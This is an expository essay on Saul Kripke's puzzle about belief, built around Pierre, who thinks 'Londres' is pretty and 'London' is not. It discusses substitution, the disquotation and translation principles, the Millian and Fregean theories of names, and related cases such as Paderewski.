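# Kripke's Pierre puzzle and the explanation of behaviour by belief and desire

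## How do beliefs explain actions, and why do names cause trouble?

Kripke's Pierre puzzle concerns belief, and belongs to both the philosophy of language and the philosophy of mind. In *A Puzzle About Belief*, Saul Kripke (1979) imagined a Frenchman, Pierre, who has heard of a city he calls "Londres" and thinks it is pretty. Pierre later moves to an unattractive part of a city he knows as "London" and thinks it is ugly, never realising that it is the city he heard about in France. There seem to be equally good grounds for saying that Pierre believes that London is pretty and that he believes that London is not pretty, yet he has made no logical mistake. Kripke offered no solution, but claimed that any account of belief must eventually address the case.

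The puzzle matters outside the philosophy of language because people use beliefs to explain and predict what others do.

### Wanting, believing, acting

*Propositional Attitudes*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Mr Xi, who gets up and heads for the fridge. Asked why, he says that he is thirsty and that there is a drink in there. This answer is enough to explain what he does because it gives us a desire and a belief: he wants to quench his thirst, and he believes that going to the fridge will let him do it. The explanation needs both. He would have no reason to open the fridge if he were thirsty but thought it was empty, or if he knew about the drink but wasn't thirsty. Someone who knew about his desire and belief beforehand could have predicted that he would go to the fridge, other things being equal. If he wanted even more to see the end of a film, for example,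 he would stay on the couch.

Philosophers call this everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by what they believe and want *folk psychology*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) points out that some writers instead use the term for a theory of behaviour that the brain supposedly stores, and others for the platitudes about the mind that ordinary people would endorse. There is also some doubt about how often people engage in the practice. Suppose John predicts that Betty will stop at a red light. He may have reasoned that Betty wants to be safe and believes that stopping is safest, or he may just know that most drivers stop at red lights. The philosopher Daniel Hutto suspects that John relies on what most drivers do, and that philosophers and psychologists have exaggerated how much people reason about beliefs and desires. He may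 well be right about traffic, but his suggestion helps less with someone like Pierre, because people have no rule of thumb for how someone who mistakes one city for two will act.

The best-known account of such explanations comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson. According to the notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Davidson took a person's reason for an act to have two parts: a favourable attitude towards acts of a certain kind, and a belief that this act is of that kind. He called the pair a primary reason and held that it causes the act. Philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein had held that a reason makes sense of an act or justifies it but is not one of its causes. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, adds that the contents of the beliefs and attitudes must bear a logical relation to the act under a particular description. Mr Xi's thirst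 and his belief about the fridge explain his walk as a trip to get a drink, but not as wearing out the carpet, although the walk may also do that.

### Belief reports and guises

A sentence such as "Mr Xi believes that there is a drink in the fridge" is a *belief report*. The words after "that" pick out a *proposition*, which is something true or false that a person can believe and a sentence can express. A proposition does not belong to any one language. Galileo believed that the earth moves and might have said "La terra si muove"; an English speaker who accepts "The earth moves" believes the same proposition.

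People also think of a thing in a particular way, called a *guise*, and a person can think of one thing under two guises without recognising it as one. Early observers knew the planet Venus as a bright body in the evening sky, which they called Hesperus, and as a bright body in the morning sky, which they called Phosphorus. Astronomers later showed that the two were the same planet. The two leading views of names disagree mainly about whether guises are any part of what a name means.

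The *Millian view* is named after the nineteenth-century English philosopher John Stuart Mill. In a section of his *System of Logic*, reproduced in the Logic Museum's *Mill on Connotation*, Mill discusses the town of Dartmouth, which lies at the mouth of the river Dart. If sand choked the river mouth, or an earthquake moved the river, the town could still be called Dartmouth, so its position is not part of what the name means. Mill compares a proper name to the chalk mark that a robber in the *Arabian Nights* puts on a house, which lets him find the house again but conveys nothing about it. In the modern version of the view, a name contributes only its bearer to what a sentence expresses. Mill went further and held that proper names strictly have no meaning. The Roman orator Cicero is also called Tully in English. If the modern view is right, "Cicero was lazy" and "Tully was lazy" express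 the same proposition. Kripke observes that "Cicero admired Tully" and "Tully admired Cicero" would then also say the same thing.

On the *Fregean view*, named after the German logician Gottlob Frege, a name also contributes a *sense*, a way of presenting its bearer. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" present Venus differently, which would explain why "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is informative and "Hesperus is Hesperus" is not. In Kripke's account of the view, the sense of a name is the identifying description the speaker would give if asked who the bearer is. One speaker may think of Aristotle as the philosopher who taught Alexander the Great, and another as the philosopher from Stagira who studied with Plato. Strictly speaking, they use the name in different senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* sets out Frege's proposal that a name after "believes that"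 refers to its ordinary sense instead of its bearer. So "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" refer to the same planet in an ordinary statement, but to different senses in a belief report.

### The case of Jones

In most sentences it does no harm to swap two names of one thing. Istanbul is Constantinople, so if Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, Constantinople does too; the example is from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem*. *Substitution* is the same swap inside a belief report, and there it appears to go wrong. Philosophers had mostly left the argument for this tacit. Kripke spelled it out:

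1. Jones is a normal English speaker who uses "Cicero" and "Tully" as names of the Roman, without knowing that they name one man. On reflection he sincerely assents to "Cicero was bald" and also to "Tully was not bald".
2. A normal speaker who sincerely and reflectively assents to a sentence believes what it expresses. So Jones believes that Cicero was bald, and he believes that Tully was not bald.
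3. Suppose that substitution never turns a true report into a false one. Cicero is Tully, so Jones also believes that Tully was bald.
4. Jones then believes that Tully was bald and believes that Tully was not bald, which is a plain contradiction.
5. But Jones is not irrational. So the supposition about substitution must be false.

The argument depends on Jones not having reasoned badly, and it is hard to see any mistake in his reasoning. At least one of his beliefs is false, but even if he were a brilliant logician, he might never discover this by thinking, because he lacks a piece of information about who had which names.

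A stronger version of the argument adds the assumption that a normal speaker who isn't hiding anything, and who has no inclination to assent to a sentence, lacks the belief it expresses. Jones has no inclination to assent to "Tully was bald", so he does not believe that Tully was bald. But by substitution, he does believe it. The person reporting on Jones, rather than Jones himself, now has contradictory beliefs.

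Aidan Gray, in *Cognitive Significance*, considers how far to trust such verdicts. In his example, Smith knew Robert Zimmerman as a child and has no idea that he became Bob Dylan. Speakers accept "Smith believes that Bob Dylan is a musician" and reject "Smith believes that Robert Zimmerman is a musician", even after they learn that Dylan is Zimmerman. Gray is wary of concluding that the two reports differ in truth, because people react to everything an utterance conveys, which can be more than the sentence strictly means. For example, "Zimmerman left Minnesota but Dylan arrived in New York" sounds fine, but sounds wrong with the names reversed, although it doesn't report anyone's beliefs. Still, in many cases of this kind people can learn to separate what a sentence means from what it suggests. With the report about Zimmerman, even philosophers, who are practised at this, often find no reading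 on which it is true. The judgement is therefore at least hard to give up, and a theory that rejects it needs to explain why people keep making it.

Many philosophers have taken the argument to support Frege. They reason that if Jones can believe one thing and deny the other, there must be two propositions, and the difference must come from the senses of the names. The first of Kripke's two reasons for hesitating is that most people who have heard of Cicero could say only that he was a famous Roman orator, and would say the same of Tully, if they had heard of Tully at all. Many people likewise know the physicists Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann each only as a leading theoretical physicist. Someone in this position attaches the same description to both names and can still wonder whether they belong to one man or two. So a difference in description cannot be what generally prevents us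 from replacing one name with the other when we report what someone believes.

Kripke's other reason is odder. The argument reports Jones's beliefs in the reporter's own words. But if names have the senses that speakers individually give them, and the reporter treats "Cicero" and "Tully" as interchangeable while Jones does not, then the reporter and Jones do not mean the same by both names, and the reporter has no right to the sentence "Jones believes that Cicero was bald but Tully was not". A Fregean can get round this, for instance by introducing two new names with exactly Jones's senses. The simple argument that people usually cite in Frege's favour, though, is not available if Frege is right. (Kripke himself went on to question whether substitution is to blame at all, since Pierre's case produces the same trouble without it.)

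### Two ways to read a report

In one way of reporting beliefs, swapping names is harmless. The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, describes Ralph, who has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat in questionable circumstances and thinks he is a spy. Ralph also knows a little about a grey-haired pillar of the community, whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach, and who he believes is not a spy. They are the same man, Bernard Ortcutt.

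"Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy" is true if read *de dicto*, as stating the thought the way Ralph would put it. The report becomes false if the description is changed to "the man at the beach", even though both descriptions refer to Ortcutt. "Ortcutt is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy" is a *de re* report. It is about the man himself, so any other way of referring to him would work equally well. One definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* is that a report is de re if terms for the same thing can replace one another in it without affecting its truth.

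De re reports can ascribe opposite beliefs about the same person and both be true. Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy, and also believes of Ortcutt that he is not. Quine thought we could accept both reports without charging Ralph with contradiction, provided we don't combine them and conclude that Ralph believes Ortcutt to be both a spy and not a spy. The same goes for Jones, who believes of one Roman that he was bald and also that he was not.

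Kripke sets de re reports aside because they allow substitution by definition, and he applies the argument about Jones only to the de dicto reading. A reader who objects that Jones does believe that Tully was bald, and just wouldn't put it that way, may be interpreting the report de re. Some philosophers would say that the objection is correct on any reading.

### What Jones will do

Suppose Jones wants to own a book by Cicero. In a second-hand shop he finds a cheap old volume titled *Tully's Offices*, thinks "a book by Tully", and puts it back. If substitution holds, Jones believes that this is a book by Cicero. He wants one, has the money, and has no other reason to leave it, so the pattern that explained Mr Xi's walk to the fridge predicts that he will buy it. De re reports lead to the same wrong prediction, because Jones wants a book by a certain man and believes of that man that he wrote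 this one.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which a failure to act looks like bad reasoning. Lex Luthor believes that if Superman is nearby, he should hide. He notices Clark Kent nearby, not knowing that Clark is Superman. If we substitute "Superman" for "Clark Kent" in reporting his belief, Lex believes that Superman is nearby. He ought then to conclude that he should hide, yet he doesn't try to. It would be unfair to blame Lex's logic, and philosophers disagree about whether the general rules that link belief to action must mention guises to avoid blaming it.

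A de dicto report that uses Jones's own names correctly explains his behaviour in the bookshop. He wants a book by Cicero, believes that this one is by Tully, and does not know that Cicero is Tully. But this explanation works only because the reporter has two names to match Jones's two guises for the same man. Pierre also has two guises for one city, but someone who reports his beliefs in English has only the name "London" for both.

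## What is the puzzle about Pierre?

The argument about Jones requires swapping one name for another inside a belief report, and Kripke designed the case of Pierre to avoid this step.

Pierre starts out as an ordinary Frenchman who speaks only French. He has never left France, but he has heard of a famous distant city, which he calls "Londres", and what he has heard inclines him to think that it is pretty. He says so: "Londres est jolie." (Salmon, in *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, reports that French speakers have told him "jolie" is not really a word for cities, and carries on regardless, like everyone else.)

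Later Pierre moves to an unattractive part of London, where the people have little education and know no French. Like them, he rarely leaves the neighbourhood. He learns English by talking to them, without a dictionary or teacher to match English words with French ones. From them he learns to call the city he lives in "London", along with the few facts they know about it, which hardly overlap with what he heard in France. He is unimpressed by what he sees, so he comes to assent to "London is not pretty" and has no inclination to assent to "London is pretty".

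Pierre doesn't take back anything he said in French. He still accepts "Londres est jolie" because he assumes that the ugly city he is stuck in and the enchanting one he heard about are different places. The puzzle is whether he believes that London is pretty.

### From what Pierre says to what he believes

We infer people's beliefs from what they say, usually without noticing. Kripke set out principles that would justify this inference. The one we used to infer Jones's beliefs from his words is the *disquotation principle*: if a normal speaker of English, on reflection, sincerely assents to "p", then that speaker believes that p. Here "p" stands for any suitable English sentence.

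Each qualification rules out a way in which someone could assent to a sentence without believing what it says. A normal speaker uses words, including names, in the standard way. A man who has named his dog London may be praising the dog when he assents to "London is pretty". "On reflection" excludes slips and confusion. Someone who assents to "Jones is a doctor" but not to "Jones is a physician" either misunderstands one of the words or could correct the mistake with a moment's thought, and until then Kripke would not use the principle to say what this person believes. "Sincerely" excludes liars, actors and people being ironic. The sentence must not be ambiguous or contain words like "you". If Pierre assents to "You are wonderful", it doesn't follow that he believes that you, the reader, are wonderful.

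Kripke half expected an astute reader to find a qualification he had missed. Salmon supplies one by requiring the speaker to be in normal circumstances, which excludes being under hypnosis, for example, or in the power of a demon who makes people nod when they mean to refuse. He specifies that Pierre's inability to translate "London" as "Londres" does not make his circumstances abnormal, even though it is unusual to live in a city without realising that it is the one you heard about at home. This seems right, because Jones also has two names for one thing without knowing it. If the clause exempted Pierre, it would probably exempt Jones as well, and the argument against substitution would then fail.

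The strengthened form also covers lack of assent, which the stronger argument about Jones relied on. A normal English speaker who isn't reticent is disposed to assent to "p", sincerely and on reflection, *if and only if* the speaker believes that p. Kripke excludes reticent speakers because people sometimes keep their beliefs to themselves, out of shyness or to avoid giving offence. He needs only the simple form for most of his argument.

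Neither form covers what Pierre says in French, so Kripke assumes a matching disquotation principle, stated in French for French sentences. He also adds the *translation principle*: if a sentence is true in its own language, its translation into another language is true in that language. Translators sometimes break this rule on purpose. A French history book may report Patrick Henry's "Give me liberty or give me death!" in French, and strictly speaking the report is false, since Henry spoke English. But a translation that is supposed to mean the same as the original must at least not turn truths into falsehoods.

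The derivation is now short:

1. Pierre is a normal speaker of French who, on reflection, sincerely assents to "Londres est jolie".
2. By the French disquotation principle, *Pierre croit que Londres est jolie*.
3. That French report translates into English as "Pierre believes that London is pretty". By the translation principle the English sentence is true, so Pierre believes that London is pretty.
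4. Pierre is also a normal speaker of English who, on reflection, sincerely assents to "London is not pretty".
5. By the English disquotation principle, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.

When a Frenchman says "Londres est jolie", English speakers conclude that he believes that London is pretty. Any principles that justify this conclusion will produce the same result about Pierre, even if they differ from these exact formulations.

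### Four ways out

Someone reporting Pierre's beliefs can disregard what he says in French, disregard what he says in English, disregard both, or take both at face value. Kripke argues that each choice leads to saying something plainly false or even contradictory.

Disregarding Pierre's French assertions could mean saying that he never believed that London is pretty. But before he left France, he was like many other people there who had heard of London and liked what they heard. Kripke imagines one of them, Marie, who speaks only French and firmly asserts "Londres est jolie". If Pierre's move could show that he never had the belief, then whether Marie has it now would depend on whether she will one day learn English in an unattractive part of London, and we could not safely say what any monolingual French speaker believes about the city.

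It is more plausible that Pierre used to believe that London is pretty and has stopped. But that would mean he has changed his mind, and he says he hasn't. He still vigorously repeats everything he ever asserted in French. Someone who knew him only as a French speaker would have no doubt that he still thinks London is pretty.

His English is just as hard to disregard. Apart from his past, Pierre is like his neighbours, who believe that London is not pretty. He speaks English as they do and knows what they know about the area. If an electric shock wiped out his French and all his memories of France, he would be exactly like them, and we would have to say that he shares their belief. But Kripke argues that a shock that only destroys memories and knowledge surely can't give anyone a new belief, so Pierre must have had this one before the shock.

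Forgetting can indirectly lead to a new belief. For example, a juror who forgets that a witness has a record of lying may begin to believe the witness's story. But the juror's opinion of the story changes, while Pierre would go on assenting to the same English sentences for the same reasons as before, so Kripke's conclusion still seems to hold.

Disregarding both languages raises the difficulties of disregarding each. Pierre would have lost a belief he insists he still has, and he might gain another by forgetting his years in France.

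If we take him at his word in both languages, Pierre believes that London is pretty and believes that London is not pretty. Yet we may suppose that he is a leading philosopher and logician who would never let contradictory beliefs pass. People blame those who contradict themselves more than those who are merely wrong, because anyone can in principle find and correct a contradiction in their own beliefs. But Pierre can't do so by logic alone as long as he doesn't know that the two cities are one. Kripke writes that Pierre "lacks information, not logical acumen," and concludes that it is incorrect to convict him of inconsistency.

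This objection relies on a premise that Kripke never states separately. Frances, in *Saul Kripke*, gives the name Consistency to the premise that anyone who believes both a claim and its negation is irrational. It needs qualifications too, since a person might hold the two beliefs at different times, or hold them subconsciously without ever having reflected on them. But Pierre holds both of his beliefs at once and will state either if asked. If he is rational, Consistency is incompatible with the principles used to attribute the two beliefs to him. Some philosophers, including Salmon, reject Consistency.

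Kripke's argument against disregarding what Pierre says is stronger than his objection to taking Pierre at his word. In the argument, he compares Pierre with Marie and with the Londoners next door, whose beliefs nobody disputes. The objection depends on a general claim about rationality, which Pierre's own story gives us some reason to doubt.

### An inference Pierre cannot draw

Someone willing to excuse Pierre's contradiction still has to deal with a variant that doesn't contain one. Suppose that in France Pierre had said, more cautiously, "Si New York est jolie, Londres est jolie aussi." He then moves to London and comes to assent to "London is not pretty", as before. By the same principles, he believes that if New York is pretty, London is too, and he believes that London is not pretty.

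These beliefs are consistent, and together they entail that New York is not pretty. The inference is *modus tollens* (if A then B; not B; therefore not A), one of the simplest in logic. But Pierre is not in a position to make it. For all he knows, "Londres" and "London" name two cities, so he would be committing a fallacy, like someone who concluded that New York is not pretty from "If New York is pretty, Paris is pretty" and "Rome is not pretty". He may well suspect that New York is pretty, and this may lead him to suppose that there are two cities.

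When people believe both premises of such an easy argument and are interested in the answer, we normally expect them to reach the conclusion. According to the belief reports, Pierre believes both premises, so we expect him to reach the conclusion, but he doesn't. Salmon, who thinks both reports are true, accepts that a complete solution must explain why Pierre's rationality doesn't enable him to draw the inference.

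### A contradiction in the report

A reporter can consistently say that someone has contradictory beliefs. But a reporter who uses the strengthened disquotation principle runs into a contradiction too, as in the case of Jones.

Kripke changes the story slightly. Pierre's neighbours now think they see too little of London to judge whether the whole city is pretty, and Pierre shares their attitude. If someone asks him in English whether London is pretty, he says, without hiding anything, that he has no firm opinion. According to the strengthened principle, he would be disposed to assent to "London is pretty" if he believed that London is pretty. He has no such disposition, so he does not believe that London is pretty. But he still assents to "Londres est jolie", so, just as before, it follows that he does believe that London is pretty.

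The reporter has now both asserted and denied the same thing, so arguing about Pierre's rationality no longer helps. Returning to the case in *À Propos de Pierre, Does He . . . or Doesn't He?*, Salmón (2023) insists that no one can both believe and not believe the same thing, although he thinks that a person can believe something and also suspend judgement about it.

Kripke also rejects the suggestion that Pierre is confused about language, like someone who calls a man a "doctor" but won't call him a "physician". That person could discover the mistake by reflecting on what the words mean. Pierre speaks French as the French do and English as his neighbours do, but he can't discover by reflecting on either language that "Londres" and "London" name the same city.

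This version looks worse than the original but is easier to resolve, because we can reject the strengthened principle and keep the simple one. Salmon regards the case as virtually a proof that the strengthened principle is not true in general. But if someone honestly says "I have no idea whether London is pretty", we ordinarily conclude that this person does not believe that London is pretty, and anyone who rejects the principle needs to explain why that conclusion is usually safe. Rejecting it also leaves the original version unresolved, because that version uses only the simple principle.

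A reporter who trusts Pierre's logic may not need the strengthened principle. Kripke points out that if a speaker is logical enough not to hold directly contradictory beliefs, assent to the negation of a sentence is a sign that the speaker lacks the belief the sentence expresses. By that test, the original Pierre does not believe that London is pretty, because he assents to "London is not pretty", but his assent to "Londres est jolie" is still evidence that he does.

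### Why a fuller description is not an answer

Everyone can see what has happened to Pierre, so the case may not seem mysterious. He assents to "Londres est jolie" and does not assent to "London is pretty". He uses both names correctly but doesn't realise that they refer to the same city. He believes the city he calls "Londres" is pretty and the city he calls "London" is not.

Kripke accepts all of this, and agrees that such a description may in a sense be complete. He objects that it leaves open whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. This is an ordinary question, and it has an ordinary answer when we ask it about Marie. The principles that give us that answer lead to a contradiction when we apply them to Pierre. We therefore need other principles that avoid the paradox, seem right, and still support the inferences people usually make. Describing Pierre in terms that avoid the question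 doesn't supply them. The description also changes the subject slightly, because when Pierre says "Londres est jolie" he is talking about a city, not about what he calls it.

Kripke compares the puzzle to the Liar paradox, which arises from sentences such as "This sentence is not true". If the sentence is true, it is not true, and if it is not true, it is. We could describe its grammar and the meaning of every word without settling whether it is true. Any theory of truth has to deal with the Liar, and in Kripke's view any theory of belief and names has to deal with Pierre. Salmon sees Kripke as following the method of the logician Alfred Tarski, who warned against treating the Liar as a joke and held that if reasoning forces us to assert something false, we have to examine all of its premises and reject at least one.

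Philosophers who share Quine's distrust of belief reports might prefer to describe only what Pierre assents to. Kripke admits that the puzzle can be used to support their view, but he thinks it does so in a different way from Quine's own arguments. Quine had argued that we could translate a foreign language in several conflicting ways that all fit the evidence, which would leave us with too many acceptable answers. But in Pierre's case we use only the usual translation from French, and every answer seems to be wrong.

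### What follows for substitution

The argument about Jones blamed substitution for an absurdity that, in Pierre's case, Kripke gets from disquotation and translation alone.

To explain why this matters, Kripke imagines a mathematician who wants to refute a hypothesis in topology, a branch of geometry. The mathematician derives an absurdity from the hypothesis, but the proof also assumes, as too obvious to question, that for any condition there is a class of exactly the things that meet it. This assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, because the class of all classes that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. So we can't attribute the absurdity to the topological hypothesis. The hypothesis may still be false, but the proof gives us no reason to think so. Kripke had gathered that a real mathematician, Cesare Burali-Forti, made a similar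 mistake when he came across a paradox about the ordinals, the numbers that mark positions in an ordering. Burali-Forti at first thought he had proved that the ordinals are not linearly ordered.

In *Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, Sider sets out the argument against the Millian view next to the argument about Pierre, with Lois Lane in the role of Jones. Lois assents to "Superman can fly" but not to "Clark can fly", so she believes that Superman can fly and does not believe that Clark can fly, which the Millian view rules out.

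The same steps work for Pierre. He assents to "Londres est jolie", so he believes that London is pretty. He assents to "London is not pretty" and not to "London is pretty", so he does not believe that London is pretty. We have reached a contradiction without mentioning Mill. We inferred belief from assent, and lack of belief from lack of assent. If we can't trust these inferences for Pierre, we need some reason to trust them for Lois.

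One difference is that the argument about Pierre requires translation, while the one about Lois doesn't. Kripke answers that substitution is itself a kind of translation. If we change "Cicero" to "Tully" and "Tully" to "Cicero" and leave all other words alone, we are in effect translating English into English. This unusual translation leads to paradox with Jones, but the standard translation of "Londres" as "London" does the same with Pierre. (Kripke also constructs a case with the single name "Paderewski", which needs no second language.)

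Ordinary translation can seem to prove that substitution is valid. Hebrew has two names for Germany, roughly "Ashkenaz" and "Germaniah", and both become "Germany" in English. A true Hebrew belief report containing "Ashkenaz" can therefore be translated into English and then back into Hebrew using "Germaniah". By the translation principle, the report stays true at every stage, so changing the name made no difference. But a Hebrew speaker could easily, like Jones, accept a sentence with one name and reject it with the other, which would seem to prove that substitution is invalid. Kripke concedes that this example is slightly less conclusive than "London" and "Londres", because "Londres" is the French version of "London".

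Kripke therefore thinks it would be foolish, at present, to draw any conclusion for or against substitution, and he does not say that Jones believes that Tully was bald. He says that in cases like those of Jones and Pierre, our usual ways of attributing beliefs are under such strain that they may break down, and that we can't use the results to refute a theory of names. This weakens a standard objection to the Millian view, but gives us no positive reason to accept that view. As Yablo (2013) puts Kripke's position in *Review of Philosophical Troubles*, the puzzle comes from principles that are not especially about names, so it is a problem for everyone.

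According to Frances, a Fregean could still say that, even if the argument against substitution fails, it is very intuitive that Lois believes that Superman flies and does not believe that Clark Kent flies. Gray's example of Dylan and Zimmerman suggests that such judgements are hard to give up. Kripke never quite says so, but Frances thinks he would reply that disquotation and Consistency are about as intuitive as principles like these ever get, and at least one of them is false.

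A Fregean might answer that we should trust our judgements about particular cases more than general principles. But our judgements about Pierre's case also conflict. It seems clear that he still believes what he believed in France and that he agrees with his neighbours about London, but it seems just as clear that he hasn't contradicted himself.

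## Which details of the case does the puzzle need?

Several features of Pierre's story might cause the puzzle. He speaks two languages, he heard different things about London in each, and he has a proper name for the city in both. Kripke and later writers changed these features to see whether the puzzle would still arise without them.

### The same description twice

Kripke thinks Pierre could attach the same description to both names for London, so he considers it misleading that what Pierre heard about the city in France hardly overlaps with what his London neighbours know about it. This difference suggests that Pierre's beliefs are consistent because he thinks that the city fitting one description is pretty and the city fitting another is not.

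Suppose that in France Pierre learns "Platon" as the name of a major Greek philosopher and comes to believe that Platon was bald. In England he learns "Plato", also as the name of a major Greek philosopher, and guesses that Plato was not bald. To hold both views consistently, he need only suppose that Greece had two major philosophers with similar names. As with Feynman and Gell-Mann, the description is too vague for him to know whether the names refer to one man or two.

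A description theorist, who holds that the sense of a name is a description that picks out its bearer, will want a description that fits only one thing, so Kripke gives a version of the case that supplies one. In this version, Pierre has never seen London, or even England, but has still learned English without a dictionary. In English he believes that London is the capital and largest city of England and contains Buckingham Palace, where the Queen lives. When he spoke only French, he believed the same under the name "Londres", and in each language he takes the description to fit exactly one city. Normally, anyone who thinks that A is the only thing with certain properties, and that B is the only thing with those properties, can work out that A is B.

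Pierre can't, because in French he was thinking of "Angleterre", "la reine d'Angleterre" and "le Palais de Buckingham" (which he pronounces "Bookeengam"). If someone shows him a photograph of a miserable area and tells him in English that it is part of London, he can keep both opinions by concluding that England and Angleterre are two countries, each with its own capital, palace and queen. The problem that arose for the names of the city now arises for the names of the country. Pierre would be wrong about a great deal, but he wouldn't have contradicted himself.

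### Descriptions without names

A description theorist could also describe England, and then whatever that description mentions. The analysis ends only if it reaches what Kripke calls "pure" properties, which we can state without names. He knows of no convincing reason to think that it would reach them, or that they would pick out only one thing if it did. For example, "a large capital on a river, with a royal palace" fits Bangkok as well as London.

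Smit (2011), in *Some Lessons from Kripke's A Puzzle About Belief*, replies that this is an old problem. Anyone who thinks that every name gets its meaning from a description must think the same of the names inside descriptions, and was therefore already committed to an analysis that eventually contains no names. Smit is right that the puzzle does not create this commitment. But if descriptions are supposed to explain what Pierre believes, they explain little until someone can give such an analysis for a name like "London".

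It is also unclear which words the analysis could safely end with, and Kripke wonders whether even "hot" would do. Suppose Pierre learned "chaud" only in France and "hot" only in England, and his experiences somehow led him to the bizarre theory that the two countries' atmospheres affect the human body so differently that what feels hot in one feels cold in the other. He might then assent to "C'est chaud" and "This is cold" at the same time without contradiction. Kripke admits that the case needs more work, and he doesn't think every pair of words will produce the puzzle. He thinks someone who learned "médecin" and "doctor" separately would conclude on reflection that they apply to the same people.

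Bertrand Russell's more radical proposal was to stop at words for things with which the speaker is directly acquainted. Kripke thinks this would mean that nobody speaks a language anyone else can understand. A description theorist could instead require that two names have the same sense only if the speaker would give the same description *in the same words*. This would block the puzzle, but the rest of the theory gives no reason for it, and no French name could then translate "London".

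### A ban on translating names

Pierre's contradiction depends on translating "Londres" as "London", so we could refuse to translate it. Kripke calls this a desperate step. Students of French learn the pair with the rest of their vocabulary. If we invented a better French word for the city, Pierre could learn that one too and be just as confused, so the ban would have to cover every name that changes between languages. English speakers would then have to say that Pierre believes that Londres is pretty, that Angleterre is a monarchy and that Platon wrote dialogues.

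Such mixtures are understandable but are not English, so under the ban we could not say in English what the French believe about London. In the ban's favour, we already leave most people's names unchanged when we translate, and could do the same with cities and countries.

But the ban would have to cover more than names. Pierre learned "lapin" in France and "rabbit" in England from different individual animals, and since he is no zoologist, he may think that lapins and rabbits are two similar species that only an expert could tell apart. He could then accept a French sentence about "lapins" and reject its English translation. When Kripke presented the puzzle at a conference, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam stressed that it extends to such words. Putnam could not tell a beech from an elm, although he used both words with their normal meanings, and Pierre could similarly wonder whether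 the trees he knew as "hêtres" were beeches or elms. We would therefore have to stop translating "lapin" as "rabbit", which Kripke considers too drastic to be credible.

Smit suggests the milder approach of presuming that a standard translation preserves truth unless there is clear evidence that it doesn't. In an example he takes from a 1983 paper by Over, Pierre is returning to London from Paris by train, through the Channel tunnel, and the train stops at a station labelled "Londres" for the benefit of French visitors. Pierre remarks that he has always wondered where Londres was, but he can't look around because he has to get to London. A passenger who knew of his confusion would naturally say that he thinks he is in Londres but not yet in London, which also explains why he stays on the train.

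This is a good description of how people would talk about Pierre. As a solution, it faces the objection about Marie, because the evidence against translating "Londres" comes from what happened to Pierre after he left France. If that evidence shows that he never believed that London is pretty, then whether our reports about Marie are true also depends on her future. Smit could say that Pierre's belief stays the same and we only lose the right to report it in English. But if a report of the belief was true when he lived in France, and the belief hasn't changed, the report should still be true.

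### One language, and then one name

The thinker doesn't have to speak two languages. The two Hebrew names for Germany, which seemed to prove that substitution is valid, also yield a paradox like Pierre's. If a Hebrew speaker accepts that Ashkenaz is pretty and denies that Germaniah is pretty, an English report of these beliefs seems to show that he believes both that Germany is pretty and that it isn't. Only the reporter needs to know English. Kripke defends translating both names as "Germany" by arguing that two such names often have no discernible difference in meaning. Having only one name for Germany doesn't make English poorer, and it wouldn't make Hebrew poorer either.

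"Furze" and "gorse" are two English words for the same shrub, and people normally regard them as synonyms. Someone who learned the words separately may still wonder whether furze and gorse are the same plant, and may accept a sentence about furze but not the corresponding one about gorse. This is Jones's situation without proper names. But we still have to swap one word for the other to derive a contradiction.

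Kripke removes this step as well. Peter learns "Paderewski" as the name of a famous pianist, and assents to "Paderewski had musical talent". Later, in a different circle, he hears of a Paderewski who was a Polish nationalist leader and prime minister. This was the same man, but Peter is sceptical about politicians' musical abilities, so he concludes that there were probably two men of that name living at about the same time. With the politician in mind, he assents to "Paderewski had no musical talent".

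The disquotation principle alone implies that Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent and also believes that he had none. Banning translation wouldn't avoid this result, because the case involves no translation. Salmon concludes from the example that the translation principle is not crucial to the puzzle.

An obvious reply is that the name "Paderewski" is ambiguous for Peter, and the disquotation principle excludes ambiguous sentences. Kripke answers that before Peter heard of the politician, he was like anyone else who knew only of Paderewski's music, and nobody would have hesitated to report his belief in the usual way. His later use of the name is just as normal if we ignore what he heard about the pianist. Asking whether his words still count as ordinary English therefore raises the same puzzle again.

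Sosa, whose 1996 discussion Smit defends, thinks that Kripke assumes the Millian view at this point. A Fregean can say that a name with only one bearer is ambiguous if it has two senses. This is a fair reply, but it still leaves the reporter, who uses "Paderewski" in one sense, with no obvious way to report what Peter believes.

David Kaplan argues that Peter has made a mistake about the name itself. In *Words* (1990), Kaplan identifies a word by its history, in which somebody introduces it and others pass it on in speech and writing. "Color" and "colour" are therefore one word, but Kaplan's "David" and David Hume's "David" are two, because different people introduced them. Peter received one name twice and stored it as two. People who don't know that Hesperus is Phosphorus don't make this mistake, because there are two names. Kaplan asks in a footnote which of these cases Pierre's resembles,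 but does not settle it. In later work, he says Peter made a "linguistic error", so the disquotation principle doesn't apply to him.

Another of Kaplan's examples casts some doubt on this answer. A Babylonian sees Venus in the evening and names it "Phosphorus" after the beautiful body seen in the morning, without knowing that they are the same. By Kaplan's account, this creates a second name that sounds like the first and has the same bearer. Someone who learned both names could be exactly as confused as Peter without making any mistake about words. It is hard to see why the history of a name, which neither person could discover by reflection, should decide whether we can report their beliefs.

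Tarnowski and Głowacki point out in *Words on Kripke's Puzzle* that Peter uses one name throughout by Kaplan's own criteria, because he intends to repeat the name he has heard, and it is the same name both times. They propose that we infer belief from assent only when each word in the speaker's mental vocabulary matches one word of the public language. They imagine Botan, a Japanese exchange student teaching at an American university, who hears "lector" and "rector" as a single word with several meanings. We shouldn't apply the disquotation principle to Botan's "I am a lector", even if he happens to pronounce it correctly. Peter makes the opposite mistake, because he has two mental entries for one public name.

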